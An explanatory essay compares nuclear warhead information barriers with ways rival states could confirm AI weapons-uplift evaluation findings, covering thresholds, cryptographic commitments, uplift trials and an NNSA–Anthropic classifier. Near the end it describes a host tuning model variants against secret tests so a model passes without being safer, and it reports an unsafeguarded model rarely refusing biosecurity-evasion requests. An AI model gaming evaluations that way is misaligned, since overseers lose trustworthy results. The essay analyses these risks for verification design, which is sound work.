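# Nuclear warhead information barriers as a precedent for confirming AI weapons-uplift findings

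## Confirming a finding while keeping its basis secret

An information barrier is a set of equipment and procedures that takes a secret measurement and releases only an agreed answer, usually yes or no. Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* traces American work on such barriers to a 1988 proposal from Brookhaven National Laboratory and describes later devices from Russia, Britain and China. The purpose in each case was to let an inspector become confident that an object is a real nuclear warhead without learning its design.

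Governments now have a similar problem with artificial intelligence. Suppose a state tests whether an AI model helps people make weapons, and a rival wants to know the result. The state cannot safely hand over its evidence, because the test questions and answers may contain weapons knowledge, and anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can run it. In both problems, the *host* is the state whose warhead or model is being examined, and the *inspector* is the state or body that wants the host's claim confirmed.

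### What the evidence would give away

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium emit neutrons and gamma rays that a detector can pick up from a few metres away, and the energies of the gamma rays show which isotopes are present. The weapon's other parts absorb or deflect some of this radiation before it escapes, which distorts what the detector measures. According to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), this distortion is a problem for both sides because it can help a cheat pass off some other radioactive object as a warhead and can also show a careful observer how the inside of a warhead is laid out.

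Even the amount of material is sensitive. The US government has declassified the fact that every American pit (the fissile core of a warhead) containing plutonium holds at least 500 grams of it, Yan and Glaser note, but a foreign designer could learn far more from an exact mass. Counting time can also reveal information, because a detector that finishes quickly was probably measuring a strong source (Tolk 2007, *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, a Sandia National Laboratories briefing).

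In the AI case, evaluators measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a weapons-relevant task with an AI model than without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large test of this kind by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. The team recruited people with a little relevant schooling and asked each to write a plan for an attack scenario. Some participants had only a search engine, some had the model from the start, and some planned without the model and then revised with it. Experts graded each plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which group it came from. The team compared average grades against criteria fixed in advance, and confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain.

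That last clause is an *uplift finding*, and by itself it reveals very little. But the file behind it holds the scenarios, a grading guide from which a reader could learn what a good plan contains, and the plans themselves, some of which the graders rated as equal to expert instruction. The file may also record the *elicitation*, the testers' effort to bring out the most the model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some dangerous-capability testing as a shared interest between rivals, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

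Researchers who run or publish a study of AI help with weapons may also inadvertently break national security laws or the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Many therefore test harmless stand-ins, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. A stand-in is easier to show to a foreign inspector, but the inspector must then judge how well results on it predict results on the real task.

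Test questions need protection even when they contain nothing dangerous. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used both public and unpublished question sets. A few participants found questions from two of the public sets posted in full online, and the team stopped collecting data early on one of those sets. A state with a reputation or a treaty at stake would have much stronger reasons to search for the questions.

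Uplift findings raise a further complication that warheads do not. An object either contains plutonium or doesn't, whatever detector one uses, but uplift exists only relative to a task, a group of people and a comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 people in a physical laboratory and found no significant difference, with 5.2% of those with AI completing the whole workflow against 6.6% of those with the internet. Both studies used models from around mid-2025, long since superseded. Their results are compatible, because answering questions at a computer is a different skill from getting cells to grow. An inspector who hears only "no significant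 uplift" cannot tell which sort of test produced it, and has to learn something about the test to interpret the answer.

### Why either side would want confirmation

Past nuclear treaties mostly avoided verifying warheads directly. They limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which satellites can see, and used agreed rules to attribute warheads to them. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, proposes that the United States, Russia and China each stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers. He argues that such a pledge would need no inspections, but concedes that it would not cap warheads. A limit on warheads, including those in storage, would require inspectors to check whether individual objects are what the host country declares. These checks become more important as arsenals shrink. Mayhew and colleagues point out that a hidden tenth of a stockpile of 4,000 matters much less than a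 hidden tenth of 100. The host has a reason to cooperate because it normally gets the same access to the other side's weapons.

The general argument also applies to AI. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that weak verification lets cheats escape and also gives an honest state grounds to break the rules before its rival does. A confirmed finding could calm a state's fear of cheating when that fear is mistaken. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* (September 2026) argues that perception may drive the risk from AI and bioweapons more than capability does. If so, a state whose model gives little help with weapons benefits when its rivals believe this. Rivals also share an interest in keeping such help from terrorists. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that American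 and Chinese delegations discussed this subject in May 2026.

None of this gives a host a reason to confirm an unfavorable finding about its own model. A voluntary procedure will mostly attract states that expect to pass, and an inspector may reasonably take a refusal as a sign that a state expects to fail.

### Three arrangements for an AI finding

Which party holds which secret depends on who supplies the test and who supplies the model. Three cases matter when designing a procedure.

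In a *self-test*, the host runs its own test on its own model and reports the result. Confidentiality is comparatively simple because all the secrets belong to the host. It is harder for the inspector to trust the result, because even a correctly computed result has no value if the questions were too easy, the host tested a model other than the one it actually uses, or the testers did not make a serious effort.

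In a *supplied test*, the inspector brings the test and the host brings the model. The inspector no longer depends on the host's choice of questions, but both parties now have secrets to protect. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives two reasons for hiding the inspector's questions from the host. A test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and a host that knows the questions can prepare the model to pass while defying the purpose of the test. The host must also prevent the inspector's software from leaking the model's weights.

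Tolk lists as a basic principle that all the software in a warhead measuring device be open to inspection, so that only the warhead is secret. The nuclear comparison begins to weaken here, because in a supplied test part of the measuring instrument is also secret.

A *warning* concerns a model that both states can obtain, for instance one whose developer has published the weights. Neither state is strictly a host, but the state that gives the warning is the one whose claim needs confirming. It has no weights to protect, but it must protect its questions and the elicitation that exposed the danger. The receiving state can run the model and build its own test, which a warhead inspector is not free to do. Still, a warning too vague to be dangerous may also be too vague to check, and each detail that helps the receiver reproduce the finding would also help a terrorist. The United States and China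 agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents, as ABC News (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, and a warning could be sent through such a channel.

### Authentication and certification

*Information barriers and authentication*, a Los Alamos paper, puts the demands on a warhead measuring system as two criteria: no classified information may reach the inspector, and the inspector must be convinced that the unclassified output truthfully represents the classified input. Each has a standard name. *Authentication* is the inspector's assurance that the equipment is honest and measures what it should. *Certification* is the host's assurance that the equipment is safe to use and leaks no secrets. (Some authors, Yan and Glaser among them, also write of "warhead authentication", by which they mean establishing that the object is a real warhead.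 Here the word refers to the equipment and the process.)

The demands conflict. An inspector who doubts a device would want to take it away after the measurement and dismantle it, but the host cannot allow that because the device has handled a secret and may still hold traces of it. Tolk therefore rules out sending a machine to the inspector's laboratory once it has measured a sensitive item. Testing the device beforehand on non-sensitive objects helps only partly. Tolk warns that such tests will miss a "hidden switch", a feature that lets an adversary make the equipment behave properly during testing and give altered results in use.

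Certification also explains the preference for yes-or-no answers, each of which reveals at most one bit of information. Repeated questions can reveal much more, however. If an inspector could keep asking whether the plutonium weighs more than some new figure, each answer could halve the remaining range, and ten could narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. The parties therefore have to fix the question, the form of the answer, and the number of times anyone may ask.

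By the same arithmetic, an AI test puts the host's secrets at less risk than the inspector's. A program that reports pass or fail on each of 1,000 questions releases up to 1,000 bits. The weights of a large model run to trillions of bits, so the results would reveal almost nothing about them. But a test question is only a few hundred characters long and can lose its value once the host has read it. When the inspector supplies the test, both sides therefore need assurance against leaks, and the host also needs to know that the test measures what the two sides agreed.

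### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptographers have tools for parts of this. The simpler one is the *commitment*, a published cryptographic fingerprint of a secret file, which prevents anyone from later swapping the file without being detected. It works like a sealed envelope. Suppose a man writes down his prediction for a football score, seals it in an envelope and gives it to a friend before the match. Until they open it together afterward, the friend cannot read the prediction and the man cannot change it.

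The digital envelope uses a hash function, a calculation H that turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing one character of the file changes the string completely. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to an unknown file, or to find two files with the same string. To commit to a file m, its owner picks a long random number r and publishes c = H(r, m). To open the commitment later, the owner reveals r and m, and anyone can check that H(r, m) equals c. The random number protects secrets that are easy to guess. Without it, if the secret were a football score, anyone could hash every plausible score and see which one matched c.

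*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies the idea to declarations about non-strategic nuclear weapons. The scheme combines hash functions from an American family and a Russian one, so that neither government has to rely on the other's alone, and it prevents either side from altering its declarations afterwards. In an AI test, the host could commit to the weights before it learns anything about the questions, and the inspector could commit to the questions before it sees any result. A commitment does not guarantee that its contents are true, so a state could still commit to a false declaration or to a weakened copy of its model.

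Opening the envelope also reveals everything inside, which a host with a secret model wants to avoid. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman has two balls, one red and one green but otherwise identical, and her colour-blind friend suspects that they are the same colour. He shows her one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or leaves them alone. Then he shows them again and she says whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she is right every time. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

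Cryptographers require three things of such a procedure. An honest prover with a true statement should succeed (completeness), and a prover with a false one should fail except with a tiny probability (soundness). The person being convinced must also see nothing that he could not have produced by himself (zero knowledge). The example with the balls meets this last condition because the friend already knew whether he had swapped them and could have written down her correct answers in advance. He is persuaded because she gave those answers without seeing his hands.

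A proof of this kind needs an exact statement, such as "The model in this commitment scored below 40 out of 100 on the test in that commitment." Somebody still has to argue from that score to the claim that the model is no help to terrorists, which is too inexact to prove this way.

### The nuclear methods and their record

Nuclear laboratories have developed three methods that are relevant to AI. An information barrier keeps the full measurement inside closed equipment and shows the inspector only whether the object has agreed attributes, such as the presence of weapons-grade plutonium. Template matching compares an object's radiation measurements with stored measurements from a reference warhead and reports only whether they match, usually also behind an information barrier. A physical zero-knowledge protocol, described in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014),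 uses neutrons to compare objects without ever recording the sensitive data.

No treaty in force has yet used any of these methods to verify warheads. In April 2026, Mayhew and colleagues described the radiation systems as somewhat mature but never used in a treaty, and zero-knowledge protocols as a promise still to be realised. Inspectors under earlier agreements could check how many warheads a missile carried, but that did not establish by measurement that each one was genuine. Laboratories have, however, run trials. Yan and Glaser report that an American template system reliably identified several types of weapons and components at the Pantex plant in Texas, while the UK–Norway Initiative worked with a mock weapon.

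A treaty looks unlikely to use information barriers soon. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic arsenals, has expired without a replacement. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed on 19 November 2026 to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

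## Choosing what to confirm

The two sides have to agree on what a measuring device will report before anyone builds it. In nuclear work the usual choice is an *attribute*, an agreed property with a threshold. The device takes a full measurement, compares one number from it with the threshold, and shows yes or no. Johnson (2000), in *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives*, compares this to the duck test, with inspectors calling an object a weapon component if it has the characteristics of one.

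Johnson sets four conditions for a good attribute. It must help separate the items an agreement covers from those it excludes. Equipment must be able to measure it in a practical amount of time. Negotiators must be free to discuss it, which rules out any property whose existence is classified. Measuring it should reveal as little else as possible.

### The attributes of a plutonium component

In December 1997, experts from the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out nuclear inspections, began work under the Trilateral Initiative on equipment for checking plutonium that still had classified characteristics. They agreed on three attributes to check: that plutonium is present, that it contains less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, and that its mass exceeds an agreed minimum (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, *Attribute Verification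 Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, 2001).

American scientists used six attributes for a demonstration at Los Alamos on 16 August 2000. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, Russian officials watched the equipment confirm, without releasing classified information, that a real weapon pit had the declared characteristics.

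| Attribute | What it shows | Threshold in the 2000 demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of plutonium | The object contains plutonium at all | Characteristic gamma-ray lines stand five standard deviations above background |
| Isotope ratio | The plutonium suits weapons better than ordinary reactor plutonium does | Less than 0.1 as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239 |
| Mass | There is a substantial amount | 500 grams |
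| Absence of oxide | The plutonium is probably metal, as in a weapon | The neutron and gamma-ray signs of oxide do not both exceed fixed levels |
| Age | The plutonium is old enough to have come from a weapon | Last purified before 1 January 1997 |
| Symmetry | The object has a regular shape, unlike scrap or powder | None of eight groups of neutron detectors differs from their average by more than 15% |

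*Age* here means the time since the plutonium was last chemically purified, as *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* explains. The cut-off date comes from a US–Russian agreement that keeps plutonium produced since the start of 1997 out of weapons.

No single attribute on the list identifies a weapon component. Johnson considers a planned American plant that would take pits apart. Its output would be old, plentiful and weapons-grade, and might also be metal, so only shape would distinguish an intact component from the plant's output. An agreement that has to make this distinction needs the symmetry attribute, but the isotope ratio could be enough if the agreement only has to exclude power-reactor plutonium. MacArthur (2001) specified a system with four attributes: plutonium presence, isotope ratio, mass and whether the plutonium is metal.

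Some of the attributes are substitutes for what the designers wanted to know. No radiation measurement can prove directly that plutonium of unknown shape is metal, so they looked for signs of oxide and reported its absence. They also hoped to detect gallium, which weapon makers add to plutonium metal to stabilise it. They abandoned the attempt after trials on plutonium known to contain gallium gave no clear signal with the available detectors.

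### Thresholds that are not secret

The isotope ratio shows how to set a threshold without disclosing a secret. Plutonium-240 builds up as fuel stays in a reactor, and weapon designers want little of it because it emits neutrons spontaneously. The United States has a public definition of weapons-grade plutonium, but Russia treats its own as sensitive. Johnson reports that the American team therefore chose a threshold of 0.1, a round number that does not refer directly to the weapons-grade definition.

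The 0.1 threshold works because most plutonium has a ratio well above or below it. *Estimering av fissilt materiale i kjernevåpen basert på passive gamma- og nøytronmålinger* (Haugstad, 2012), a report from Norway's defence research establishment, uses a published model of weapons-grade plutonium with 6.0% plutonium-240 and 93.3% plutonium-239, a ratio of 0.064. Johnson puts the typical ratio for reactor-grade plutonium at about 0.25. Because counting time was limited, the equipment could misread a ratio by perhaps 10%, so it might measure the weapons-grade material at anywhere from 0.058 to 0.071 and the reactor-grade material at anywhere from 0.225 to 0.275, both well away from 0.1.

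A mass threshold was harder to agree on. The Los Alamos demonstration could use the declassified 500-gram minimum for American pits. In 2001 Langner and colleagues still had no agreed figure for the Trilateral Initiative and expected it to depend on the particular stock of plutonium. The later AVNG machine, which Russia's weapons laboratory at Sarov built with American laboratories, used a threshold of 2 kilograms.

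To test that machine, the Russians made four sealed sources of plutonium oxide, which Livke, Hauck and colleagues describe in *Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG*. One had too little plutonium, one had too little plutonium and the wrong isotopes, and one clearly met both requirements. The fourth held 2.006 kilograms at an isotope ratio of 0.107, just above both thresholds, so it should pass on mass and fail on isotopes. Such sources let experts check where the machine's result changes without using anything classified.

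Choosing a threshold also involves a tradeoff, because a stricter one accepts fewer fakes but rejects more genuine items. Johnson leaves this choice to the negotiators, because it depends on which mistake would do more damage. The choice hardly matters for plutonium isotopes, since few items fall near the threshold.

AI models have no such gap. Their abilities vary by degree and rise with successive releases, so a threshold that separates today's models cleanly may soon have several models close to it. Negotiating the threshold can also reveal information. If a host insists on a limit of 40 points out of 100, its rival may guess that the host's model scores a little under 40. The parties could avoid this by tying the limit to something outside both countries' programmes, such as the median score of human experts or the score of an older public model. They could then argue for the number without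 mentioning either side's results.

### What raw radiation data reveal

Haugstad's report shows why inspectors cannot simply have the data. At one of the energies he considers, gamma rays travel only about two millimetres through plutonium before being absorbed or scattered. A detector a metre or more away therefore receives gamma rays only from the thin outer skin of a plutonium ball. A bigger ball has a larger skin and emits a stronger signal, so the measurement reveals the ball's outer radius but gives little direct information about its mass.

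The isotope ratio comes from comparing two gamma-ray lines with nearly the same energy, one from each isotope. The metal weakens both by nearly the same amount, so the calculation doesn't require the object's shape.

Neutrons supply the mass. Most of them escape from the core, and almost all come from plutonium-240: about 55,000 of the 56,000 neutrons that a kilogram of the model material emits each second. Counting them gives the mass of plutonium-240, and the isotope ratio then gives the mass of plutonium-239. Simple geometry does the rest. If the ball has outer radius *R* and contains a mass *M* of metal with density *ρ*, the hollow inside it has volume

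(4/3)π*R*³ − *M*/*ρ*,

and from this anyone can work out the thickness of the shell. Two measurements that sound like routine checks on material together disclose part of a design.

This calculation assumes a bare, spherical core. In an assembled weapon, the surrounding layers weaken the gamma rays. Haugstad found that changing the material of one layer changed the reduction from a factor of roughly a hundred thousand to roughly ten billion. The design of these layers is secret, so an inspector cannot calculate the core's mass from the signal. Haugstad therefore recommends making these measurements on the bare core.

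He also points out an easy deception, in which a thin plate of plutonium with the right area would send the same gamma-ray signal towards the detector as a complete ball. Measuring from several directions and at several energies would help expose the plate, but each extra measurement also collects more information about a genuine core.

British scientists tested these ideas on real weapons. The United Kingdom's *Verification of nuclear disarmament* (2003) reports measurements on warheads and parts from three types: a free-fall bomb, the Chevaline warhead and the Trident warhead then in service. In some cases the team could estimate the isotopes, the mass of fissile material and, to some extent, its arrangement. Interpreting the data often required knowledge of the design, but the paper warns that someone might work backwards from the raw data to the design. The scientists then tried this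 on their own measurements. Based on this exercise, the United Kingdom's *Verification of nuclear disarmament* (2005) concludes that some of the techniques would need an information barrier.

### Question sets

An uplift finding can take three main forms: a score on a set of questions, a difference between groups of people in a controlled trial, or an expert panel's judgement. Some studies combine them. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, gave question sets to people with and without AI.

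A test score is the simplest finding to confirm. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. A score becomes a yes or no once the parties agree on a pass mark, and a computer can do the marking if the questions have fixed answers. But a score describes only the model, so someone still has to argue that a high-scoring model would make its users more successful.

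Question sets also become less useful over time. OpenAI reports that its Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model's training data might have included the test material, the company built a private set from 20 more recent flaws. In a set that small, each item is worth five percentage points, so one lucky success can push a model's score over a threshold.

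Fresh questions can also come from unpublished research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of Bio-Probe, a test that uses 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the result supports the hypothesis.

Developers seldom rely on one test set. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical evaluations. (A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model.) Two governments would need a rule for combining the eight results into a single answer they could confirm. They could fail any model that exceeds the limit on even one test. That rule is cautious, but with eight chances to fail, an honest host will sometimes fail by chance. Averaging the scores avoids this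 problem but could hide a dangerously high score on one test if the other seven are low.

The parties must also specify which version of the model they mean. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of one OpenAI model with the same underlying weights but different safeguards. On biology benchmarks, the testers found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct improvement. When asked for help evading biosecurity screening, an early version with its external filters switched off rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every time, as the versions with full production safeguards already had.

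The claim that a model gives no help with weapons could be true of the public product, which has safeguards, and false of the weights without them. A rival worried about terrorists using the product would ask about the version with safeguards, but one worried about the host government or thieves copying the weights needs the result with safeguards removed.

### Controlled trials

A trial measures uplift directly, but it is slow and noisy. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices worked without guidance on laboratory tasks that stood in for making a virus, attending up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main outcome required success at three of the tasks. Only nine people across both groups achieved it, and they were split almost evenly between the two.

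Some results from the same trial point the other way. On one task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, which just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). Someone free to choose the analysis after seeing the results could have answered either yes or no to whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had registered their main outcome in advance, and two rival governments would have to do the same.

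How researchers code what participants did can matter as much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the notebooks and AI conversations from this trial. In one task, participants chose materials at a computer, then assembled them by hand. The original coding counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded at the bench, which made lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several options, some of them wrong. Only 29 ended up using both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%.

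Mistakes by the models may therefore explain part of the low uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, and expect that new trials could show greater uplift. A confirmed "no" from a trial should include the date and the model version, because it can become misleading within a year.

### Expert judgement

Experts can consider dangers that no test question covers, and they can do so without writing down the details. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would produce sensitive information about biological threats. They worked in a secure setting and shared no details outside the testing group. OpenAI withheld the findings but published the verdict, which Turner quotes, that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation".

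In effect, the two experts acted as a human information barrier, taking in secret material and releasing only a short verdict. An inspector who doubts the verdict cannot test them like a machine, because there is no threshold to examine or calculation to repeat. A panel can vote yes or no, but that confirms only how these people voted, and the main thing to negotiate becomes who sits on the panel. A rival government would presumably want some of its own experts on it, who would then learn the secrets.

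Experts can also predict the result of a test that has not finished. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the trial by Hong and colleagues. Comparing such forecasts with the eventual result gives a panel a track record, which a single verdict does not provide.

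OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations for a "High" biological rating from those for the more serious "Critical" rating. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both models in that release received a High rating for biological and chemical capabilities. A rating like this already has the form of a threshold finding, but published ratings often rest on a mixture of tests and judgement. It would suit an information barrier if a fixed rule determined the rating from the test results.

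For some newer tests, even the developer has no threshold. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of one in which the model had to run a simulated laboratory project that used harmless organisms and would take several weeks in reality. OpenAI says it does not yet know what result would count as concerning uplift. Until someone sets a threshold, the result cannot be turned into a yes or no.

### Why a yes or no needs a stated confidence

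Suppose a trial puts 50 people in each group. Without the model 10% succeed, and with it 20% do. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, but chance affects both figures. The usual 95% margin on a difference between two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *n* people in each group, is

1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*].

Here that is 1.96 × √(0.0018 + 0.0032), or about 0.14. The interval runs from 4 points below zero to 24 points above.

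Suppose the agreement allows uplift of up to 20 points. If the inspector asks "Did the trial find significant uplift?", the answer is no, because the interval includes zero. The answer to "Did the trial show that uplift is below 20 points?" is also no, because the interval extends to 24. The host could truthfully announce the first answer as good news even though the trial had settled very little. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the margin falls to about 7 points and the interval runs from 3 to 17. Both answers are then yes, because the trial shows that there is uplift and that it is within the limit.

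The wording also affects how the host behaves. A host that only has to avoid a finding of "significant uplift" benefits from a small, noisy trial. If it must instead show that uplift is below a limit, a small trial makes that harder, so it has a reason to pay for a larger one. The second question is therefore much better for an inspector, as long as the agreement states both the limit and the confidence.

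In their laboratory trial, for example, Hong and colleagues estimated that people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to complete the main workflow as people without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because the upper limit is between 2 and 3, this result would pass a rule that the model must not triple the success rate but fail a rule that it must not double it. When the team later pooled all five tasks, the best estimate was 1.42 and the upper limit was again 2.62.

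An agreement also needs a rule about retesting. If a model that should fail has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck, and the host may run the test ten times and report the best result, the chance of a false pass rises to about 40%.

### How many questions to allow

Repeated questions can expose a model's score just as they can expose a warhead's plutonium mass. Suppose an inspector may ask only whether a percentage score exceeds a given number, but can choose the number each time. The inspector starts with 50, then moves to 25 or 75 depending on the answer. Each answer halves the range in which the score could lie, so seven answers narrow it from 100 points to about 0.8.

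A rival could learn from an exact score how close the host is to the limit, and from the scores of successive models how fast its programme is advancing. The parties should therefore fix the thresholds and the number of questions before the first test, since one fixed threshold, used once for each model, reveals very little.

Even with a fixed threshold, an inspector who can repeat a noisy measurement can estimate the value behind it. Plutonium with a true isotope ratio of 0.095, measured by equipment with a typical error of 10%, would pass the 0.1 threshold about 70% of the time. An inspector who saw 100 results could estimate the ratio well from the proportion of passes. AI scores have the same weakness, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs.

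Splitting a test into parts also leaks information. Separate verdicts on tasks such as planning, acquiring materials and laboratory work would show a rival where the host's model is strongest, much as the separate gamma-ray and neutron results show the shape of a pit. A single combined verdict hides this, but makes it harder for an honest host that fails to learn why.

When the inspector supplies secret questions, the host can learn from the verdicts too. It could submit many slightly different versions of a model and use the results to work out what makes a model pass. It might then prepare a model that passes without being any safer, a form of sandbagging. Limiting the number of tests protects both sides by restricting how much each can learn from the verdicts.

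### Turning classified knowledge into a usable rule

One recent project shows how a government can share something useful from classified knowledge without revealing the knowledge itself. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Its specialists began testing in April 2024 whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could help people misuse nuclear technology, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top-secret environment.

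After a year of such testing, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a safeguard. As Anthropic described in 2025, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy, at a classification level that it could share with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a *classifier*, an AI system that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. Like the 0.1 isotope ratio, the list turns sensitive knowledge into a rule that people without access to that knowledge can apply.

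Checking the classifier was also difficult because the NNSA could not release its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA, generated hundreds of artificial ones, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked that the scores matched the intended labels, and the two repeated the process to improve the result. The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

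These figures imply that roughly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas hardly any conversations in real traffic concern nuclear weapons. Zero false alarms on a limited number of harmless prompts also doesn't show that the false-alarm rate is low enough for real traffic. With 100 harmless prompts, for example, that result is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber real detections when almost every conversation is innocent.

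Anthropic applied the classifier to a portion of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about current affairs. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

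The classifier only classifies conversations, so it does not measure uplift and cannot confirm that a model is incapable of helping. The partners were also friendly, so Anthropic had no reason to suspect the NNSA of writing a misleading list, but a rival government would have to consider that possibility. Biology may be harder still, because the same work can contribute to a vaccine or a weapon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative discusses a case from Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse in which a user asked about research that could have contributed to a biological weapon. Because the work explicitly focused on weakening the pathogen, Claude supplied the information and Anthropic's classifiers did not block it.

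## Building a warhead measuring device that both sides trust

Once two states have agreed on an attribute and a threshold, someone has to build the measuring device. Detecting the plutonium is the easier part. *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant 2019), a history of British research in the field, argues that the main problem is designing and building equipment that both parties can trust.

### From the detector to the light

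*Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012) reproduces a gamma-ray design from 2000 that has the main parts of an information barrier. The host first places the object, still in its closed container, in front of a detector, usually a cooled crystal of very pure germanium. Each gamma ray that stops in the crystal frees an electric charge in proportion to its energy. Electronics sort the resulting pulses by size, and the counts gradually build up into the spectrum that the host needs to hide, a graph with peaks at the energies typical of each isotope.

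A tungsten iris between the object and the crystal opens and closes like the one in a camera, keeping the radiation at a rate the detector can handle. The detector needs a moment to process each pulse and misses any that arrive in the meantime, so a strong source could otherwise overwhelm it. The iris also makes it harder to work out the source's strength from the counting time, because observers don't know how far the iris has opened.

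The electronics sit inside opaque, earthed metal boxes. Working circuits give off faint radio signals, which an eavesdropper might use to reconstruct some of the data if the metal didn't block them. A small computer finds the relevant peaks, calculates the agreed quantity and compares it with the threshold. Most of its components are on a single board, which leaves less to inspect.

The answer leaves the box through a one-way path, such as an optical fibre with a light source at the inner end and a sensor at the outer end, so nobody can use the display to send commands to the computer. The display needs little more than a red light and a green one.

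A separate circuit called the security watchdog monitors the enclosure and shuts the system down if someone opens it. The intruder then finds no data, provided that the computer stores it only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. The barrier that Britain and Norway later built also erases its data in normal use. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), its electronic unit deletes everything it has collected as soon as it has shown the result.

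Erasing the measurement data protects the host, but it also destroys evidence that could settle a dispute. After a red light, nobody can check the spectrum to see whether the host cheated, the detector drifted or another radioactive source interfered. In the British–Norwegian device, red could mean either that the declared material was absent or that there was too little of it. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) reports that American, Russian and IAEA experts never settled how to resolve a failed measurement, or what it would imply for the other items in their programme. An AI test that showed only pass or fail and then wiped its records would also need a rule for handling failed results.

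### The American and Russian machines

Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, launched the Trilateral Initiative in September 1996. It aimed to give the agency a system for confirming that surplus American and Russian weapons material did not go back into weapons.

Cliff and colleagues describe four levels of verification that the three parties considered. At the lowest, the agency would have received only material that its owner had already processed to remove every secret property. At the highest, monitoring would have begun when a warhead came off its missile. The parties chose the second-lowest level, in which inspectors would measure secret forms of material without trying to confirm that they came from warheads. The measuring machine therefore only has to recognise plutonium with the three agreed attributes, which is much easier than recognising a weapon.

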